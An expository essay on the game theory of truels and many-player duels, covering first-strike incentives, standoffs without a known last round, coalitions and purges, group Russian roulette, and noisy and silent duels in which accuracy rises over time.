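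The early shots in a truel of several rounds also depend on the assumption that players care who outlives them. In the case above, whoever fires first is already sure to die, and its shot only decides who survives. Players who did not care what happened after their deaths would have no reason to take that shot, and could all wait until the last round. The reason to shoot in the last round is much stronger, since the shooter saves its own life or permanently removes a rival. An armed actor with a known final opportunity to strike is therefore a plausible danger even if it isn't spiteful. It is less certain that this danger extends back to the start of the game.

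### Being nobody's preferred target

In six of the eight patterns of dislike, one player is neither rival's antagonist. That player is the sole survivor whenever the three fire in turn over more than one round. A rival who is about to die would rather leave this player alive than the other one, so it never shoots this player.

Such a player fares worse in a one-round truel. If it fires last and its own antagonist is B, B must kill it to survive, even though B would rather kill A.

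This advantage resembles that of the weakest player in truels with unequal accuracy, who escapes while the stronger two shoot each other. Here all three are equally deadly, and who avoids being targeted depends only on the players' feelings about each other. Everyone in this model knows exactly whom everyone else dislikes. But feelings are harder to observe than weapons, and an actor that wrongly believed it was nobody's enemy could hold fire at the wrong time.

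### Firing all at once

If there is only one round and all three players decide simultaneously whether to shoot, they cannot all hold fire in equilibrium, because any one of them could kill a rival without risk while the others did nothing.

There are two equilibria no matter which opponents the players dislike. Either A shoots B, B shoots C and C shoots A, or they shoot in the opposite direction round the circle, and everyone dies in both cases. No player can save itself by changing its target, and sparing its victim would only let that victim outlive it.

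If one player is nobody's antagonist, there is a third equilibrium, in which that player holds fire and the other two kill each other. But that player isn't sure to survive a single simultaneous round, because the two circular patterns, in which all three players die, are still equilibria. In comparing their results, Bossert and colleagues say that such a player is sure to survive, but their own analysis doesn't support this.

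Adding more rounds removes even this chance, and in equilibrium nobody survives. If two players are left after a round, they shoot each other in the next, since shooting is better for each whatever the other does. The plan in which two players kill each other and the third lives therefore fails, because either of the two would rather hold fire. That player still dies, but its killer is left to fight the third player, and both of them die as well. A player who is about to die prefers this to letting the third player live.

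### No last round

Suppose A, B and C fire in turn and the truel has no last round. *Quantum two and three person duels* describes the result as a paradoxical stalemate in which everybody survives.

If A kills B, C has the next turn. C then kills A, because it knows A would shoot it at the first chance and because it would rather have no rivals anyway. If A kills C instead, B has the next turn and kills A. B and C face the same problem on their own turns, so whoever shoots first is certain to die, while all three survive if nobody shoots. In a game with a last round, someone eventually has a turn after which nobody can reply. This game has no last round, so all three hold fire and the outcome is a standoff.

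The bystander enforces this peace. Once one player kills another, the bystander is in a duel with the killer and has the first shot, so it shoots. This holds even if the bystander never promised to defend the victim and doesn't care about the death, and even if the victim had no way to strike back. With four perfect shots, a killer might be safer, because the three survivors could settle into a standoff of their own.

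When players fire simultaneously, a killer and a bystander who survive the same round will shoot each other in the next, and both will die. The killer still does worse than under peace, so holding fire remains an equilibrium. A bystander gains from a fight between its rivals when players fire in turn, because it ends up as the only survivor, but under simultaneous fire the fight kills it too, so it has a reason to prevent one.

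More ammunition can therefore make a truel safer. *Truel in the Sun* quotes Kilgour and Brams, who list this among their more robust findings. They also list the deterrent effect of an indefinite number of rounds, which can stop players from trying to get the last shot.

Besides the standoff, the game has an equilibrium in which players shoot. Suppose that A most dislikes C, C most dislikes B and B most dislikes A, and that everyone expects each player to shoot its antagonist at the first opportunity. If A holds fire, B will shoot A, C will shoot B, and C will survive. If A shoots C, B will shoot A and survive. A dies either way and would rather B survived, so it shoots C. B and C would reason the same way on their turns. Removing the last round therefore makes peace possible but not certain, because under the same rules, weapons and preferences, two of the three players die if each expects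 the others to shoot.

### When the shots can miss

The bystander is less of a threat if it might miss. Suppose all three players have the same accuracy *p* and any two survivors fight to the death. After a kill, the bystander fires first in the remaining duel, so by the duel formula the killer wins with probability (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*).

| Accuracy of all three players | Killer's chance of winning the duel that follows |
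|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 1 | 0% |

Let sole survival be worth 1 and death 0. Even if nobody retaliated after a miss, a player would gain by shooting only if the killer's chance of going on to win were greater than the value of a standoff. Players who hit half the time therefore hold their fire if a standoff is worth more than a third, and players who hit nine times in ten do so if it is worth more than about a tenth.

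More accurate weapons thus make peace easier to keep among three players but harder between two. With three players, the first shot leaves the bystander unharmed, and the shooter has to fear the bystander's accuracy. A model with only two nuclear powers could therefore give the wrong answer about whether better weapons make a first strike more tempting.

### An end that nobody can date

Real contests end, unlike an infinite game, but a truel can be certain to end and still have no known last round. In the 1998 version of their paper on backward induction, Kilgour and Brams find that the players always shoot from the start if the number of rounds has a limit, but may all cooperate and never shoot if it has none, even though the game is sure to end.

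Suppose A, B and C are perfect shots who fire in that order, and after each round the truel continues with probability *c*. If C fires while both rivals are alive and kills one, the truel stops with probability 1 − *c* and C and the other rival both survive. Otherwise a new round begins and the surviving rival kills C. B has the same odds if it shoots C, because A has already fired in that round. A has no such chance, because whichever rival it shoots, the other kills it before the round ends.

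Write *u*₃ for the value of surviving with both rivals and *u*₂ for the value of surviving with one, with death worth 0. Holding fire is better if *u*₃ is greater than (1 − *c*)*u*₂, that is, if

*c* > 1 − *u*₃/*u*₂.

With the values used in *Quantum two and three person duels*, *u*₃ = 1/3 and *u*₂ = 1/2, the players can keep the peace as long as the chance of another round is above one in three. A truel that continues with probability one half can therefore be peaceful throughout, even though it lasts only two rounds on average, while a truel of exactly one hundred rounds begins with shooting because the players know when it will end.

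The example assumes that the chance of another round, *c*, never changes. If players saw signs that the contest was nearly over, *c* would fall, and once it fell below the threshold they would shoot. A known upper limit on the number of rounds also leads them to shoot, however unlikely they are to reach it, because they can reason backwards from the limit.

*Is life unbounded?* (Brams, 2020) uses the human lifespan to explain the difference between an end and a limit. Everyone dies, and nobody has a confirmed age above 122, but there is no age at which one more year is impossible. People who treat life as bounded plan backwards from its end, while those who treat it as unbounded look ahead from where they are. Brams's example of backward planning is the Cuban missile crisis, in which American officials tried to follow each possible move and counter-move to its conclusion.

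In a bounded game, backward reasoning leads to shooting only if the player with the last move gains by it. Players in these truels do gain, because they always want fewer rivals. Two powers that both preferred peace to any war would have no reason to shoot, even on the last move, so the crisis ending without war does not necessarily contradict the claim that players in these truels shoot when the game is bounded.

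Kilgour and Brams also wrote an essay, "Games That End in a Bang or a Whimper", which appeared in a collection on the far future of the universe. According to Catholic Books Review, it compares bounded and unbounded games and concludes that play without a fixed endpoint promotes hope. The John Templeton Foundation's *Far Future Universe* (2000) lists Brams among the scientists and theologians who met in Rome that November to discuss how the universe might end. In a truel, the reason for hope is that without a known last round, a player who kills one opponent has to expect the other to shoot back.

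### Two players who value the future

With only two players, there is no bystander to discourage an attack, so peace has to depend on something else. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Duels, Truels, and Game Theory* describes how easily a duel becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, although both would be better off if neither did. Its example is the period before the First World War, when each side feared that the other would mobilize first.

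In *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel*, Kehagias avoids the dilemma by giving the players nothing to gain from killing. Each player earns one point for every round in which it is alive, and each round of delay multiplies a point's value by a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1. Both players decide simultaneously whether to shoot, there is no last round, and neither is a perfect shot.

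In this duel's only two equilibria in stationary strategies, either both players always shoot or neither ever does. Peace is much better for both players. If both hit half the time and *γ* is 0.9, constant shooting gives each player only 42% of what it would earn under peace.

But the peaceful equilibrium is fragile because it requires complete trust. A player whose rival will never shoot is already safe, so it gains and loses nothing by killing the rival. If the rival shoots with any positive probability in each round, however small, the best reply in stationary strategies is to shoot every time. The equilibrium also disappears if killing brings any reward, which is why Brams and Kilgour find a race to pre-empt in their power-sharing duel even when the parties value the future highly.

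Peace is more stable if each player threatens to keep shooting once the other has shot, as in Kehagias's other duel. A player who shoots first and misses then starts a war. In the same example, a player who breaks the peace can expect to earn only about three-quarters of what it would earn by keeping the peace. Kehagias proves that these strategies form an equilibrium for every discount factor.

He also considers players who agree to hold fire until a certain round and shoot from then on. This is never an equilibrium, because each player would gain by starting one round early. The duel has no last round, but a date on which both sides expect war has the same effect as a last round would.

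Threats can also support stranger arrangements. If the players value the future enough, they can shoot for a fixed number of rounds and then stop for good. They keep shooting until then because a player who holds fire too soon sets off a permanent war. Some players with accuracies of a tenth or less can also settle into firing only at regular intervals. These equilibria are worse for both players than peace from the start. They are a reason for caution about the peaceful equilibrium too, because a threat of retaliation can sustain almost any pattern once both sides expect it.

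### If the players can make agreements

In all these models each player decides alone. Cooperative game theory instead studies what groups could achieve with binding agreements. Its best-known solution is the core, which contains the outcomes that no player or group can improve on by breaking away.

Bossert and colleagues use two versions of the core. In the α-core, a group can overturn an outcome only if it has a single plan that makes all its members better off whatever the outsiders do. In the β-core, the group can choose a different plan for each thing the outsiders might do, as long as each makes all its members better off. This makes outcomes easier to overturn, so every outcome in the β-core is also in the α-core.

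When the players fire simultaneously, survival of all three is in both cores for any number of rounds. A player who breaks away alone cannot be sure of gaining, because a rival might shoot it in the first round. Two players who break away together cannot be sure that both will gain, because the third might shoot one of them. All three have no reason to break away together, because no other outcome is better for everyone.

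The test favors peace because it assumes that a potential traitor allows for the chance that its rivals are already shooting, although they have just agreed to hold fire. A player who trusts its rivals to keep their word expects them not to shoot. In the last round this trust makes betrayal profitable, so the agreement has to be enforceable.

No such agreement is stable when players fire in turn. A and B can agree that A will shoot C immediately and B will hold fire. Both prefer this to having two rivals, and C dies before its first turn. With only one round, the sole core outcome is that A survives with the rival it dislikes less. With more rounds, the only possible core outcome is that A survives alone. If B and C both dislike A more than each other, they can combine against it, and the core is empty.

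The argument for A surviving alone relies on a peculiar deal that few real coalitions would form on. Suppose the agreed outcome is that A and the rival it dislikes less live, and A's antagonist dies. A can offer the antagonist a new deal, in which A shoots the other rival first and then the antagonist. The antagonist accepts because it was going to die anyway and prefers that fewer players outlive it.

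| Type of truel | Survivors in equilibrium | Survivors in the α-core | Survivors in the β-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, one round | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 |
| In turn, several rounds | 1 | 1, or core empty | 1, or core empty |
| Simultaneous, one round | 0 or 1 | 1 or 3 | 3 |
| Simultaneous, several rounds | 0 | 1 or 3 | 3 |

In simultaneous truels, the α-core includes an outcome with a lone survivor only if that player is nobody's antagonist. In that case, it also includes the outcome in which all three survive.

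### Doubts about both predictions

The two methods differ most over simultaneous truels of several rounds, where one predicts that nobody survives and the other that everybody can. Bossert and colleagues doubt the first prediction because everyone dies in the first round only if the shots form a circle, which players who cannot communicate have no way to arrange. If A and B both shoot C while C shoots B, A survives. If all three chose their targets at random, the shots would form a circle only a quarter of the time, and otherwise one player would survive.

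If the players can communicate well enough to arrange a circle of fire, they could instead agree to hold fire, which all three prefer. But each might then break the agreement, and *Truel in the Sun* lists the fragility of pacts among Kilgour and Brams's robust findings.

Bossert and colleagues reply that breaking the agreement alone is a bad idea if another round follows. A lone traitor kills one rival, then faces the other in a duel that kills them both. Two traitors who shoot each other leave the third player as the only survivor, and two who both shoot the third player die in the duel that follows. A traitor comes out ahead only when another player also breaks the agreement and the choice of targets happens to favour the traitor. Peace is therefore plausible even without enforcement. They conclude that each method could be right in different circumstances, and that the cooperative prediction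 is more convincing where players can communicate and coordinate.

This defence of an unenforced peace works in every round except the last, when no duel follows and a player who alone breaks the peace eliminates a rival and survives. Players who expect treachery in the last round have less reason to keep their word in the round before. The defence is therefore stronger for contests with no known end than for those with a fixed number of rounds, to which Bossert and colleagues apply it.

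## Duels among four or more players

A kill in a truel leaves a duel, whose value is easy to calculate. With four players, a kill leaves a truel, so a player must work out how each possible truel would go before choosing a target. With five players, the player must work out how each possible four-player game would go, and so on.

Mastrakoulis and Kehagias prove in *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* that their game, in which everyone must shoot, has an equilibrium for any number of players. The players fire in a fixed order, and only the last survivor receives a payoff. All the accuracies differ and lie strictly between 0 and 1.

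The proof works up from small games, assuming at each step that every game with one player fewer has a solution. If the shooter hits, play moves to one of those smaller games, and if the shooter misses, the turn passes on. This gives one equation for each player who might be about to fire. The equations have exactly one solution, because somebody is bound to hit eventually. A player's choice of target affects only one equation, through the value of the smaller game that a hit would leave. The best target is therefore the rival whose death leaves the smaller game that the player is most likely to win, whomever the others are currently aiming at. If everyone follows this rule at every stage, the result is an equilibrium in stationary strategies.

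With three players, this rule gives the usual advice to fire at the stronger rival. That advice no longer holds with four players, because a strong opponent can be useful in a truel if they draw another opponent's fire.

### Shooting the weakest, and other surprises

In one of the computed examples, players A, B, C and D fire in that order with accuracies of 0.7, 1, 1 and 0.5. A's best target is D, the least accurate player. If A kills B, C fires next and kills A, because A is now a more dangerous rival than D. If A kills C, B kills A for the same reason. But if A kills D, B and C are each other's most dangerous rivals, so B kills C. A then has the first shot at B, with a 0.7 chance of hitting.

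A wins this game 66% of the time, although two of its three rivals never miss. Aiming at either of those two would reduce A's chance to 17%, because hitting one would be fatal to A. If A could miss its first shot on purpose and everyone had to shoot after that, its chance would be 56%. A therefore has a positive first-strike incentive, but only against the rival who threatens it least.

Alliances can also appear without any agreement. When A, B, C and D fire in that order with accuracies of 0.80, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.50, A fires at D, D at B, B at C and C at A. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias describe this as two teams, A with B and C with D, because each player fires at the one who is aiming at its teammate. No player in the model values a teammate's survival, however. A's shot at D helps protect B, but A takes it because it gives A the best chance of winning.

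Three weak players can combine against a strong one in the same way. With accuracies of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.70, all three weak players fire at the strongest, because killing another weak player would leave a truel that the strongest would probably win. The strongest fires at the most accurate of the three. Even so, the strongest wins 49% of the time if the weakest player starts, and 67% if the strongest starts. The three weak players together have only a 27% chance of hitting the strongest in a full round, while the strongest has a 70% chance of hitting with each shot.

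Mastrakoulis and Kehagias found many games with circular shooting, including one with seven players, but no condition on the players' accuracies that guarantees it. The circle also usually breaks after the first death. A ranking by strength is therefore much less useful with four players than with three for an outsider trying to predict who will attack whom. The players must know everyone's exact accuracy and trust the others to make the same calculation.

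### Whether the weakest still does best

In *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation* (2011), the biologist Archetti asks whether the weakest player's advantage persists in larger groups. He wants to explain why natural selection does not eliminate weaker competitors. In his model, a random draw decides who fires each shot, nobody holds fire, and only the last survivor wins.

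He assumes that the players are close enough in accuracy that, in any truel, the weakest is the most likely to win and the strongest the least likely. With four players, everyone except the weakest then fires at the player just below them in accuracy. The second-weakest, for example, wants to kill the weakest and take over its favourable position. The weakest has no one below it, so it fires at the strongest.

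| Player's accuracy | Fires at the player with accuracy | Chance of dying first | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 20.6% | 17.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 29.4% | 21.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 26.5% | 27.1% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 23.5% | 33.8% |

(Archetti prints 17.6% for the strongest player, but his formulas give 17.8%, which also makes the four chances of winning add up to 100%.)

The weakest of four players still does best, but for a different reason from the one in a truel. A fairly accurate opponent aims at it from the start, whereas nobody shoots at the weakest player in a truel. The strongest player is the least likely to die first, because only the weakest player aims at it. In the truel that follows, both of its opponents aim at it. The weakest player benefits if it survives until three are left, because its opponents then start shooting at each other.

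Archetti says that the same targeting rule applies with more players, although he does not attempt a complete analysis. In Ferguson's truel of almost equally accurate players, the chances of winning, from strongest to weakest, were 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If Archetti is right, the corresponding chances are 1/8, 5/24, 7/24 and 3/8 with four players, and 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% with five. However many players there are, the weakest has one and a half times an equal share and the strongest has half of one. Being weakest therefore remains an advantage in a larger group, although the weakest player's own chance of winning falls as players are added.

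This result holds only when the players differ little in strength. Archetti warns that it fails if the gaps are extreme, and the weak trio above lost about half the time or more to a player nearly five times as accurate as the best of them.

He also drops some unrealistic assumptions, though only for three players. One version lets the target shoot back immediately, so both can die in the same exchange. When the players' accuracies are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the weakest player wins 39.9% of the time, the middle player 19.6% and the strongest 19.0%. In the remaining cases, nobody survives. Immediate retaliation makes attacking more dangerous for the weakest player, but it also makes the fight between the other two deadlier, and here the second effect is larger.

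Collateral damage has the opposite effect. Suppose a fraction of each player's hits kills the bystander instead of the intended target. With the same three accuracies, a fraction of one-eighth gives every player exactly a one-third chance of winning. Above one-eighth, the strongest player is the most likely to win. If half of all hits kill the bystander, the choice of target makes no difference, and each player's chance of winning is proportional to its accuracy. A weak actor should therefore expect little protection from its rivals' conflict if they cannot confine their attacks to each other.

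The results for whole populations also concern three-player fights. If a newcomer with accuracy *a* enters a population whose members all have a lower accuracy *c*, both opponents aim at the newcomer, who wins with probability *a*²/[(*a* + *c*)(*a* + 2*c*)]. This is greater than one-third only if *a* is more than twice *c*, so a small improvement in accuracy is a disadvantage. If some fights are duels, where better accuracy always helps, the strong, middle and weak types can instead take turns at being common.

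### When larger groups hold fire

None of these players can choose not to shoot. The following calculation extends the standoff among three players who never miss to larger groups. It is an illustration and does not come from the published papers.

The players never miss. They take turns to fire or hold fire, and there is no last round. Each wants above all to survive, and then to have as few surviving rivals as possible, no matter which ones. After a kill, the next surviving player in the order has the move. Everyone knows all of this and expects the others to reason the same way.

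With two players, the one who moves fires and wins. Three players hold fire, because the bystander would shoot whoever killed first.

With four players, the first to move can safely shoot one of the others, because the three survivors will then hold fire. The shooter is left with two rivals instead of three. A threat to avenge the victim would not be credible, because the avenger would have to kill the shooter and would then be in a duel with the last player, who would have the next shot.

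With five players, taking revenge no longer harms the avenger. If A kills B, four are left, and C can fire safely at anyone. C will have two rivals afterwards whether it kills A, D or E, so its preferences don't determine whom it shoots. A should shoot if C would then kill D or E, but hold fire if C would kill A.

Suppose that any player who fires kills whoever fired last. Five players then hold fire. With six, the first to move can shoot safely because the remaining five will hold fire. With seven, a shooter would leave six players, and the next to move would kill the shooter. A group is therefore stable only when it has an odd number of players. A group of one hundred would lose one member and then stop shooting, much as in the puzzle of the lions and the lamb.

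Now suppose that each shooter kills whoever is due to move next, perhaps because that rival could act soonest. With five players, A kills B and C kills D, then A, C and E hold fire. A survives and faces two rivals instead of four, so five is no longer a stable number. With six, E also kills F, which again leaves A, C and E. With seven, the same three shots leave A, C, E and G, and G then kills A. A can foresee this, so seven players hold fire. Each stable number is one more than twice the previous one, so the next two are 15 and 31.

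The shooters might also choose their targets at random. In a group of five, if A shoots, A then has a two-thirds chance of surviving C's shot. Holding fire is better only if surviving with four rivals is worth more than two-thirds as much as surviving with two. If surviving as one of *n* players is worth 1/*n*, holding fire is worth 1/5 and shooting is worth (2/3)(1/3) = 2/9, so A shoots. If surviving in a larger group is worth little enough, no group of more than three holds fire.

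| Whom the shooter kills | Numbers at which everyone holds fire |
|---|---|
| Whoever fired last | 3, 5, 7, 9 and all larger odd numbers |
| Whoever is due to move next | 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on |
| Anyone, at random, if surviving in a crowd is worth little | 3 |

All three habits are compatible with the same weapons, rules and preferences. An observer who knew only those things could not predict whether five armed players would hold fire, or whether adding a sixth would make the group safer.

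The pattern could also fail in other ways. Whether a group is stable depends on what would happen with fewer players, so doubt about one small group creates doubt about larger ones. If the players were not confident that three would hold fire, the first of four to shoot could no longer count on being safe afterward. A known last round would also change the result, as it does with three players. If shots could miss, a player might attack in a group that would otherwise be stable.

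### Whether only three can keep the peace

Three is the only number above one that is stable in every row of the table. This is relevant to Knuth's claim that universal passing is optimal only with three players. The claim was already circulating among puzzle enthusiasts in 1993, when James Allen recalled in a newsgroup discussion an analysis in which a ceasefire holds "if and only if N = 3".

The claim is wrong for players who want only to survive, since they never need to shoot, however many players there are. For players who also want fewer rivals, it is true in the calculation above if players choose targets at random and surviving among many rivals is worth little, but false if players take revenge. Chow pointed out that such arguments assume each player has one optimal strategy, although with more than two players it is not obvious that one exists or that it is unique. He wanted a precise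 definition of "optimal", then a proof that such strategies exist.

The standoff among three players arguably does not depend on anyone's choice of target, because after one death the next shooter has only one rival left to aim at. In every larger group that might hold fire, the first shooter has to guess whom the others would target.

David Karr disputed another argument in the newsgroup discussion, that somebody must shoot if endless waiting is worth nothing and shooting offers some chance of winning. His counterexample is a lifeboat that will sink unless one of its three passengers jumps out. The one who jumps has a 1% chance of survival, and the other two are saved. Waiting forever is fatal, but each passenger may still prefer to wait for someone else to jump. If all three are equally likely to do so, waiting gives each a 67% chance of survival. With ten passengers under the same rules,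 the chance would be 90%, so the temptation to leave the dangerous move to others grows with the size of the group.

Karr did not think the lifeboat was a good comparison for the truel under discussion. One player never missed and was the preferred target of both rivals, so that player did best by firing immediately. The lifeboat better fits contests in which the first to act is always worse off than those who wait.

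### Coalitions that cannot shrink any further

The numbers 1, 3, 7 and 15 also appear in a theory of how ruling groups purge their members. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008) study people who have different amounts of power and cannot make binding promises. Under majority rule, any subgroup with more than half of the group's power can remove the rest, but its members must consider whether they would be purged next.

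Suppose everyone has nearly the same power. A group of two is unstable, because the slightly stronger member can remove the other. In a group of three, any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part. A group of three is therefore stable, unless one member is more powerful than the other two combined.

Groups of four, five and six are unstable because three members can seize control and then trust one another not to purge further. In a group of six, those three must together hold slightly more than half the power. In a group of seven, three members are too few to seize control, and any larger faction would later be purged down to three. The members who would lose out in that second purge refuse to join the first, so a group of seven is stable. The next stable size is 15.

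These are the same sizes as in the shooting game in which each player kills whoever is due to move next. In both games, a group can shrink safely only if there is a smaller stable group with at least half as many members. In the purge game, a group of three is safe because an attacker needs an accomplice and nobody can recruit one, whereas a player with a gun can attack alone and is deterred only by what the survivors would do next.

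The shooting game therefore better describes actors that can strike alone, and the theory of purges better describes those that need partners. In either case, a small group is not automatically safer than a large one. Removing one member of a stable group of seven leaves six, who then have reason to remove three more.

### Many players firing at random

In the puzzle known as group Russian roulette, everyone in a room simultaneously shoots another person chosen at random, and every shot kills. The survivors repeat this until one person or nobody is left. The puzzle models general panic, in which nobody chooses a target or considers holding fire, but it does not estimate how likely such panic is.

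The chance that one person survives can be worked out by hand for small groups. It is zero for two people, because they shoot each other. With three, it is 75%, because everyone dies only if the shots form a circle. It falls to 59% with four people and 47% with five.

As the group grows, the chance of a sole survivor keeps rising and falling instead of settling at one value, as van de Brug, Kager and Meester (2015) prove in *The asymptotics of group Russian roulette*. It returns to roughly the same value each time the starting number of players is multiplied by *e*, or about 2.718. Cator and Don (2016) calculate in *Self-averaging sequences which fail to converge* that, for very large groups, the chance moves between about 47.7% and 52.9%.

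The swings occur because each round is highly predictable. A person in a large group survives a round with probability close to 1/*e*, or 37%, so 1,000 people fall to about 370, then 135, then 50. A group of 2,718 falls to about 1,000 in the first round and then follows the same path. The number of survivors varies by chance, but the typical deviation grows only with the square root of the group's size. This variation is too small to erase the starting number's effect on how many people are left when the group becomes small and the result is decided.

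Cator and Don show that such swings are to be expected in any process that leaves about the same fraction of the group after each round, as long as the random variation is small compared with the size of the group. The size of the swings depends on the process. Van de Brug and colleagues compare the shooting with a game in which each player tosses a biased coin and has the same 1/*e* chance of staying in. In large groups, the chance that nobody is left varies by only 0.4 percentage points in the coin game, compared with about five points when people shoot one another.

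## Duels in which accuracy improves with waiting

In a game of timing, each player has one bullet and an accuracy that rises from 0 at time 0 to 1 at time 1, whereas accuracy was fixed in the games so far. Kun (2018), in *Silent Duels and an Old Paper of Restrepo*, describes two duelists who run towards each other until they stand nose to nose and cannot miss. The longer a duelist waits, the more accurate the shot, but the more likely the opponent is to shoot first.

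According to Alpern and Howard's *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize* (2018), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, were the first to study these games extensively, between 1948 and 1952. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* sets this work aside as a different type of duel. A game of timing is about when to fire, while a truel is mostly about whom to fire at.

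### When players hear the shots

In a noisy duel, each player hears the other fire. A player who fires and misses has no bullet left, so the rival can wait until time 1 and hit with certainty. The first shot therefore decides the duel whether it hits or misses.

Let the players' accuracies at time *t* be *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*). If the first player fires at time *t*, they win with probability *p*(*t*). If the rival fires at that time instead, the first player wins whenever the rival misses, which has probability 1 − *q*(*t*). Early in the duel the second number is larger, so the first player would rather the rival fired. The two are equal when

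*p*(*t*) + *q*(*t*) = 1.

The rival's calculation leads to the same equation, so both players fire at that moment. A player who fires earlier takes a less accurate shot than necessary, and one who plans to fire later gives the rival time to take a more accurate shot.

If both accuracies equal *t*, the players fire at time 1/2. *Three Way Duels* (Ha, 2019), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, also considers a player with accuracy *t* facing one with accuracy *t*², who improves more slowly at first. They fire at time 0.618, the solution to *t* + *t*² = 1. This is later than in the equal case because the second player poses little threat early on. The player with accuracy *t* wins 61.8% of the time and the other wins 38.2%.

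Waiting is worth less if the contest might end before anyone fires. *Stochastic Marksmanship Contest Games with Random Termination* (Saito and Dohi, 2015) surveys games of this kind, in which two players fire at separate targets and the first to hit wins. Suppose both players' accuracies equal *t* and the contest is equally likely to end at any moment between 0 and 1. A player whose rival has missed should then fire at time 1/2 rather than wait for a certain hit, because the contest may end first. Under the paper's equations, firing first becomes as good as letting the rival fire first when accuracy reaches 1/4, compared with 1/2 when the contest cannot end early.

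### When a miss goes unnoticed

In a silent duel, a player learns that the rival has fired only if the shot hits. If both miss, the duel is a draw. No fixed firing time is optimal any more. Suppose both players' accuracy at time *t* is *t*, and one player always fires at time 1/2. The other can fire just before that and win about half the time. After a miss, the first player doesn't know it is safe to wait and still fires at 1/2, so they win only about a quarter of all duels.

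Each player therefore wants to fire slightly before the other, unless the other is sure to fire before time 0.414. In that case, it is better to wait until time 1 and hope that the rival misses. The rival would then want to wait too, and each would again try to fire slightly before the other. The players have to randomise so that neither can predict when the other will fire.

The right way to randomise follows from a short calculation. Count a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2, and write *S*(*t*) for the probability that the rival has not hit by time *t*. A player who fires at time *t* wins if the shot hits and the rival has not hit already. If the shot misses, the player draws if the rival misses too. The expected payoff is

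*tS*(*t*) + (1 − *t*)*S*(1)/2.

The players are equal, so each expects 1/2, and every firing time that they use must give this payoff. Putting *t* = 1 into the formula gives *S*(1) = 1/2, and it follows that

*S*(*t*) = (1 + *t*)/(4*t*).

Nobody can have hit before the earliest firing time, so *S* equals 1 at that time, which must therefore be 1/3. After that, *S* falls at a rate of 1/(4*t*²). This rate is the density of the rival's shots at time *t* multiplied by their accuracy, *t*, so the density is 1/(4*t*³).

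Under this density, 62.5% of shots come before time 1/2, when players in the noisy duel would fire. The average firing time is still exactly 1/2, because some shots come much later. But the earlier of the two shots comes at 0.417 on average, so secrecy makes the shooting start sooner.

Secrecy has a similar effect when the players are unequal. With accuracies of *t* and *t*², Ha finds that both players may fire from time 0.481 onwards in the silent duel, but wait until 0.618 in the noisy one. In the silent duel, the less accurate player waits until the very end with a probability of about 7%. The more accurate player's chance of winning minus their chance of losing hardly changes, from about 24 percentage points in the noisy duel to 25 in the silent one.

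Ha also works out what happens if two equal players cannot fire until they are fairly accurate. If the silent duel starts at an accuracy below 1/3, nothing changes. If it starts at 0.4, each player should fire immediately with a probability of 62.5% and otherwise wait until at least time 0.5. If it starts at 0.5, both should fire immediately. A confrontation that begins after both sides have built effective weapons may therefore involve no waiting.

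Players who can fire only at set moments do not always need to randomise. Romanuke studies silent duels of this kind between players with the same linear accuracy, and finds that both should shoot halfway through if accuracy rises steeply enough for the number of moments available.

### Adding more players

In the solved games with three or more players, each player fires at a target rather than at a rival, and the first to hit it wins and ends the game.

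Ha solves the noisy race for three players who all have accuracy *t*. If one player fires and misses, the other two are in a noisy duel, which each wins half the time. Letting a rival fire first at time *t* therefore gives a player a (1 − *t*)/2 chance of winning, which equals the chance of winning by firing, *t*, at time 1/3. The first shot comes at that time. If it misses, the second comes at 1/2, and if that also misses, the third comes at 1. By the same argument, the first shot among *n* equal players comes at time 1/*n*.

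Alpern and Howard solve silent races among *n* equal players, for any *n* and any payoff the players receive if everyone misses. If they share the prize in that case, the earliest shots come at an accuracy of 1/(*n* + 1). If they get nothing, the earliest shots come somewhat later, because a miss leaves a player worse off.

| Number of equal players | Noisy: first shot | Silent, prize shared if all miss: earliest shot | Silent, no prize if all miss: earliest shot |
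|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

In all three versions, the first shot comes earlier when there are more rivals. Letting a rival shoot first is worth less because, if that rival misses, others are still in the race. In the silent race with a shared prize, the first shot comes at 0.42 on average with two players and at about 0.30 with three.

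Rewarding every player when all the shots miss does not delay the shooting. If the reward is worth 0.8 of a win to each of three players, their earliest shots come at an accuracy of about 0.16, because they lose less by missing. However, 70% of the shots miss, compared with 53% when there is no such reward. None of these races has a payoff for never firing, so they can show when shooting would start but not whether it would.

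Ha left the three-player silent race unsolved, but Kurisu's *On a Three-Person Silent Marksmanship Contest* (1980) had already solved it for a wide class of unequal accuracies, with no prize if everyone misses. When all three players have accuracy *t*, the earliest shots come at time 0.283. If one player has the lower accuracy *t*^1.5, they come at 0.358, and that player waits until the very end 44% of the time. If two players have the lower accuracy, the earliest shots come at 0.389. Two players with accuracy *t* would start at 0.414 without a third player. Adding a third makes the shooting start earlier, but by less if that player has the lower accuracy.

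In *The existence and uniqueness of Nash equilibrium point in an m-player game*, Presman and Sonin (2006) extend the silent race to any number of players with different accuracies, and call the game "Shoot later, shoot first!". They prove that it has exactly one Nash equilibrium under mild assumptions about how accuracy rises, and show how to construct it. The accuracies and the rules are therefore enough to determine how everyone plays, which is not the case in many truels.

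Noisy races are harder to solve when the players are unequal. For players with accuracies *t*, *t*² and *t*³, Ha calculates that the fastest should fire first at 0.507 and the middle player at 0.522. But if the middle player waits until 0.522, the fastest does better by firing just before then, and whatever time they choose before 0.522, a slightly later one is better. Ha concludes that no equilibrium with fixed firing times exists and conjectures that the players must randomise. The difficulty arises partly because the model treats time as continuous. If the players could move only in small steps, the fastest could fire in the last step before 0.522.

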